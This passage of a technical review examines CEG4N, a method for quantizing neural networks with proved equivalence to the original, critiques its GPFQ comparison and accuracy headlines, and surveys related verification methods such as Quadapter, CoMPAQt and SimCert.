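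GPFQ scored 23.33% on iris_3, which is worse than guessing among three species and suggests that something went wrong with the method in this setting. Matos and colleagues had modified GPFQ for the comparison and wrote that no existing technique allowed a fair one. In the thesis, GPFQ received the bit widths that CEG4N had chosen for its own rounding method, and only the samples CEG4N had started with (three flowers for Iris and ten images for MNIST).

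Having so little data handicaps a method that fits its weights to data, but this may not be the whole explanation, because GPFQ did well on MNIST with ten images. Matos and colleagues suspect that GPFQ, which treats each neuron separately, struggles when a layer has few neurons. Matos Júnior adds that GPFQ tends to set small weights to zero, which would harm networks that already have many zeros. The experiments tested neither idea, though giving GPFQ the rest of the Iris data would have been an easy start. They also lack a comparison with ordinary 8-bit rounding, which many engineers would try first.

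Matos Júnior also used NNEquiv to check GPFQ's networks against the originals, and only 8 of 31 passed. Some of the networks that failed had lost almost no accuracy, which supports the case for checking equivalence directly. The result is less useful as a comparison of the two methods, because CEG4N keeps only networks that pass and GPFQ is not designed to preserve equivalence. The count also can't be verified from the thesis, where the table for Seeds repeats the MNIST results by mistake, with one network marked equivalent in one table and not in the other. None of the nine Iris entries passed, so at least seven of the eight successes must come from the missing Seeds results.

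### Proved equivalent, but less accurate

The accuracy tables also show that the proofs cover little of the input space. CEG4N's quantized version of iris_3 passed verification, but its accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%. All the Iris accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test set apparently held 30 flowers. That would mean the quantized network classified at least three of them differently from the original. If the proof is correct, those flowers lie outside the critical regions.

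Matos Júnior reports larger accuracy losses in the thesis. Quantization reduced the accuracy of a 64-pixel MNIST network with 50 hidden nodes from 84.60% to 77.28%, even though NNEquiv had accepted the quantized network at δ = 0.01. The two versions therefore classify at least 732 of MNIST's 10,000 test images differently. On Seeds, accuracy dropped by 21.43 points for a network that had passed the equivalence check.

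A quantized network can be more accurate than the original and still behave differently from it. One quantized version of iris_10x2 rose from 90% to 96.67% accuracy, which means it classifies at least two test flowers differently from the original. GPFQ's version of iris_15x2 was also more accurate than the original but failed the equivalence check, so a user who wants both accuracy and equivalence has to test for each.

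### The 72% and 163% headlines

The abstract of the 2022 paper claims models with "up to 72% better accuracy" than state-of-the-art techniques. The abstract of the journal paper, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, puts the figure at 163%. Neither abstract explains the calculation, but each figure can be reproduced from the results for a single Iris network.

| Headline | Network | CEG4N | GPFQ | Gap | Calculation that fits |
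|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | iris_3 (2022 paper) | 83.33% | 23.33% | 60 points | 60 / 83.33 = 72% |
| 163% | iris_10x2 (thesis) | 96.67% | 36.67% | 60 points | 60 / 36.67 = 163.6% |

CEG4N's accuracy is 60 percentage points higher than GPFQ's in both rows, or 18 flowers out of 30. The earlier paper's 72% is this gap divided by CEG4N's accuracy, while the later paper's 163% is the gap divided by GPFQ's. The earlier and later results would be 257% and 163% if both were divided by GPFQ's accuracy, or 72% and 62% if both were divided by CEG4N's. The apparent improvement between the two papers therefore seems to come from a change of denominator. The calculation that reproduces the 163% relies on the results in Matos Júnior's thesis, which presents them alongside the journal's figure.

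Both "up to" figures describe the most favourable case in the paper's tables, against one competitor that had very little data. On the MNIST networks, the largest in the accuracy comparison, CEG4N beat GPFQ by at most about 3 points.

The evidence for efficiency is also indirect. Matos Júnior concludes that CEG4N reduces the computational demands of networks, but the experiments recorded bit widths, not memory use, speed or energy on a device. The savings depend on the hardware. Many processors handle numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, so a 17-bit weight may take up 32 bits unless the software packs the weights together, and unpacking them takes extra computation.

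## How other methods give guarantees for quantized networks

CEG4N combined two older lines of research. In one, researchers try to prove that a finished quantized network has some property, usually robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's decision. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that a network quantized with few bits can be robust at an input where a version with more bits is not, so a proof for one bit width does not carry over to the next. In the two-weight network, adding bits likewise did not always preserve equivalence.

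In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) model the network's integer arithmetic directly as an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method is sound, so it never accepts a false property, and complete, so with enough time it always reaches an answer.

The other line of research compares two networks. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, prove that a quantized network is equivalent to its original up to a margin δ (here a tolerance, not the radius of a region). Their program encodes both networks, one in real numbers and one in integers, which makes it much harder to solve than a program for one network. They therefore split the problem across hundreds of processors, which let them verify many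 cases that researchers had considered infeasible.

This method does not search for bit widths, so if the proof fails, an engineer has to choose another quantization and try again, a step CEG4N automates. But it checks the integer network, whereas CEG4N checks the dequantized one. Such a verifier could in principle replace ESBMC or NNEquiv in CEG4N's loop, though each round might then need a computing cluster.

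### Preserving one stated property

Quadapter, a tool from 2024, chooses a bit width for each layer without a loop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, start from a property that the original network already has: every input in a region I produces an output in a set O. For robustness, I is a box around an image and O contains the outputs that give the highest score to one particular class. Quadapter then works in two passes:

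1. **Backwards from the output:** it calculates how far each layer's values may move from their original values without the output leaving O.
2. **Forwards from the input:** for each layer in turn, it tries bit widths from the smallest up, bounds the values that the rounded layer can produce, and keeps the first width that stays within the limits. If no width does, it reports "unknown".

In an invented example, a hidden value is h = 0.8x, where x runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Class A's score is h − 0.22 and class B's is 0. A's lead is smallest at x = 0.4, where it is 0.1, so Quadapter lets h change by just under 0.1 in either direction. With one bit after the binary point, the weight 0.8 becomes 1.0 and h changes by up to 0.12, so Quadapter rejects it. With two bits, the weight becomes 0.75 and h changes by at most 0.03, so Quadapter accepts it. The rejection was unnecessary, because a weight of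 1.0 only increases A's lead. Using the same limit in both directions simplifies the calculation but can require more bits than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness on eight networks for images of digits and clothing, with 250 tasks per network. Quadapter found suitable bit widths in 1,801 of the 2,000 tasks. The largest networks had four hidden layers of 512 nodes, and the digit version took about 20 minutes per task. Depth was a bigger problem than width, because the backward pass underestimates the safe range a little more at each layer. With six hidden layers of 100 nodes, the success rate fell to 71%.

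These tasks were easier than CEG4N's in two respects. Each covered the region around a single image, whereas CEG4N's bit widths must work in all the critical regions at once. Zhang and colleagues also used only regions where a fast approximate method could already prove the original network robust.

If the original network chooses one class throughout a region, preserving its robustness there amounts to top-1 equivalence, since both networks must choose that class everywhere. The two guarantees differ for other properties, such as the absence of a backdoor, a small patch that makes a network assign almost any image to an attacker's chosen class. Quadapter can also preserve this property, though the guarantee is statistical because it relies on a random sample of images. If the attacker's class is 0, a quantized network could start classifying 3s as 8s without violating the property. It would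 fail an equivalence test, which requires both networks to choose the same class for every input in the region.

Like CEG4N, Quadapter guarantees a network's behaviour only in the region it checks. On the largest network for classifying clothing, it reduced accuracy from 88.7% to an average of 76.0%. A relaxed version, which lets some hidden nodes exceed their limits but still enforces the property at the output, kept accuracy at 83.1%.

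*ARQ* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to search for the bit widths that give the largest certified radius of robustness within a limit on size or computation. The certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. In many cases the quantized networks matched the original network's accuracy and robustness with 1.5% of the operations. The certificate does not guarantee agreement with the original, because a quantized network can be robust at an input and still assign it a different class.

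### Matching the original on every input

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, accept that a quantized network will sometimes disagree with the original and try to recognize when it might. Their system, CoMPAQt, uses the quantized network's confidence, meaning the gap between its highest score and the runner-up. For each class c, it calculates a bound before deployment:

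d_c = the highest confidence with which the quantized network chooses c for any input that the original assigns to another class

When the quantized network chooses class c with confidence above d_c, its decision must match the original network's. CoMPAQt passes any less confident decision to a more precise network.

For example, if both inputs to the two-weight network range from 0 to 1, the 3-bit version's highest-scoring disagreement with the original is at the edge of class B, next to (0.35, 1). There it outputs A with a score of 0.0143, so any output of A with a higher score is safe. Outputs of B are always safe, because the 3-bit network never outputs B where the original outputs A. At (0.34, 1), the disagreement outside CEG4N's proved box, the 3-bit score is 0.006, so CoMPAQt would pass the input on and recover the original's decision. It would pass on one sixtieth of all possible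 inputs, although the two networks already agree on half of those.

Finding d_c exactly for a real network takes a lot of computation. Rounding turns each node's output into a step function, and encoding an 8-bit step function takes ten binary variables, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt replaces the steps with a sloping band that contains them, which takes one or two. The resulting bound on d_c can be too high but not too low. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser bound, whereas CEG4N gives no guarantee if it times out. CoMPAQt also accounts for the rounding of activations, which CEG4N's proofs omit.

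The main version tries networks at 8, 12 and 16 bits and uses the original if none is confident enough, so it returns the original's decision for 100% of inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that it needs 3.8 times less computation than the original on average. They calculated this from the square of the bit width and did not measure time or energy. An ordinary 8-bit network needs about half as much computation as the version that starts at 8 bits. It agreed with the original on 97% to nearly 100% of test inputs, but this agreement is not guaranteed.

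The lowest-precision network helps more on some tasks than on others. On MNIST, the 8-bit networks were confident enough for only 7% to 15% of test images, so starting at 12 bits was more efficient than starting at 8.

CoMPAQt needs more memory, because storing separate networks at 8, 12, 16 and 32 bits takes 68 bits per weight, more than twice as much as the original alone. It therefore suits a device with storage to spare but little power, while CEG4N produces one smaller network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also offer a version that uses several separately trained low-bit networks and warns the user when none is confident enough. This version's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a confident answer from the second network matches that network's own full-precision version, which may disagree with the original.

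CoMPAQt's largest fully connected network has two hidden layers of 50 nodes and about 42,000 weights. It is close in size to the largest network CEG4N has handled, but CoMPAQt's guarantee covers every possible input rather than a few small boxes of the input space.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters using small networks trained for the ACAS Xu task. With CoMPAQt, the aircraft followed exactly the same paths as with the original networks. With ordinary 16-bit networks, the paths differed by 4,669 feet on average, and with 8-bit networks by 72,104 feet. A single change in advice alters every later input, so even rare disagreements can have large effects.

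### Which method was first?

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write in their abstract that their work is the first to formally guarantee that a quantized network's classifications are consistent with the original's. As worded, this is too broad, because CEG4N had proved top-1 equivalence on chosen regions three years earlier. In the body of the paper, they claim only that theirs is the first quantization mechanism that is fully consistent for all inputs. CEG4N does not contradict that, because its proofs cover only those regions.

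Zhang and colleagues call Quadapter the first method to choose bit widths that provably preserve desired properties. They describe CEG4N as concurrent work and cite its journal version, although its workshop paper appeared two years before Quadapter. Their claim holds for properties the user can specify freely, but CEG4N was earlier in choosing bit widths under a proof of equivalence.

### Larger networks, looser certificates

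In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that one rare failure should not disqualify a compressed network. They prove that the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most ε on at least a given share of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99%. SimCert analyzes both networks together to find linear upper and lower bounds on the difference between their outputs. It then converts these bounds into a guaranteed share with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the difference. An older method used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only its range.

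The certificates can be very conservative. In an example with one input, Li and colleagues raise the guaranteed share from 13.9% to 23.6%, but the linear bounds in that example already imply a share of about 78%. One can calculate this directly because the input is uniformly distributed. The calculation is harder for networks with many inputs.

SimCert's largest test used CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 2,048 nodes. Li and colleagues had compressed these by pruning, which removes nodes, rather than quantization. They varied 30 pixels per image. When the guarantee had to hold for 99.99% of inputs in the region, the certified radius was only 9% to 20% larger than the one an existing tool, NeuroDiff, could prove for all of them. SimCert can therefore handle such large networks mostly because it uses approximate bounds, as NeuroDiff does, and much less because it tolerates rare failures.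 Tolerating them is also a risk, since an attacker can search for the remaining 0.01%.

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) use zonotopes to calculate how far a quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which it can stretch. They pass one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, add directions to cover the effects of rounding, and subtract the results. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The simplest version took 0.002 seconds on average, and a tighter version took 0.4 seconds.

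At an input radius of 0.012, the tighter version bounded the difference to an interval 1.4 wide on average, against 8.5 for an older method. At a radius of 0.10, the older method did better, with a width of 435 against 706. The tolerance of 0.05 in Matos Júnior's thesis allows an interval only 0.1 wide. At a radius of 0.074, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%. Real quantization error should shrink with extra bits, so at that radius the bounds mostly reflect the method's approximations.

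| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Largest network, in hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEG4N | Same decision, or outputs within ε | Boxes around chosen samples | 50 |
| Quadapter | One stated property | For robustness, a box around one image | 2,048 |
| CoMPAQt | Original's decision, with help from larger networks | All | 100, fully connected |
| SimCert | Outputs within ε for a given share of inputs | A box around one sample | 10,240 (pruned) |
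| Debbas and colleagues | A limit on the difference in outputs | A box around one sample | 300 |

The figure for CEG4N refers to the largest MNIST network it verified. It also succeeded in a few runs on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden nodes but only five inputs.

### How hard the problem is in theory

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a network already stored in a fixed number format is NP-complete, just as it is with exact arithmetic. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić had proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe puts it beyond the class NP. Many researchers took this to mean that quantization makes verification fundamentally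 harder, but the 2021 result concerns properties that can refer to individual bits, and it treats the number format as a separate part of the problem.

Their theorems concern the safety of one network, not the equivalence of two, but they suggest that finite precision alone does not keep verifiers like CEG4N's from handling larger networks. The type of network can matter more. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take graphs as input and combine information from all of a graph's nodes. Unless the size of the graph is limited, verifying these networks is (co)NEXPTIME-complete, which is provably harder than NP.

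### How later researchers have used CEG4N

Zhang and colleagues discuss CEG4N most directly. They object that it cannot preserve general properties such as the absence of backdoors, and that its frequent equivalence checks take too much computation, with a practical limit of about 100 nodes in 20 minutes. The first objection is fair. The second is right that checking is computationally demanding, but the main obstacle is the difficulty of a single proof rather than the number of checks, since every completed run in the 2022 experiments needed only one.

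Li and colleagues agree with CEG4N's argument against relying on average accuracy, but cite it again when they argue that guarantees for every input are too strict. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not cite it. Quadapter, CoMPAQt and SimCert do not use CEG4N's loop, so CEG4N has been at most a point of comparison for them.

QNNRepair (2023), which shares two authors with CEG4N, Cordeiro and Xidan Song, repairs a network after quantization by adjusting its weights instead of searching for new bit widths. Zhang and colleagues list it among techniques for limiting the loss of accuracy, which does not require a proof of equivalence.
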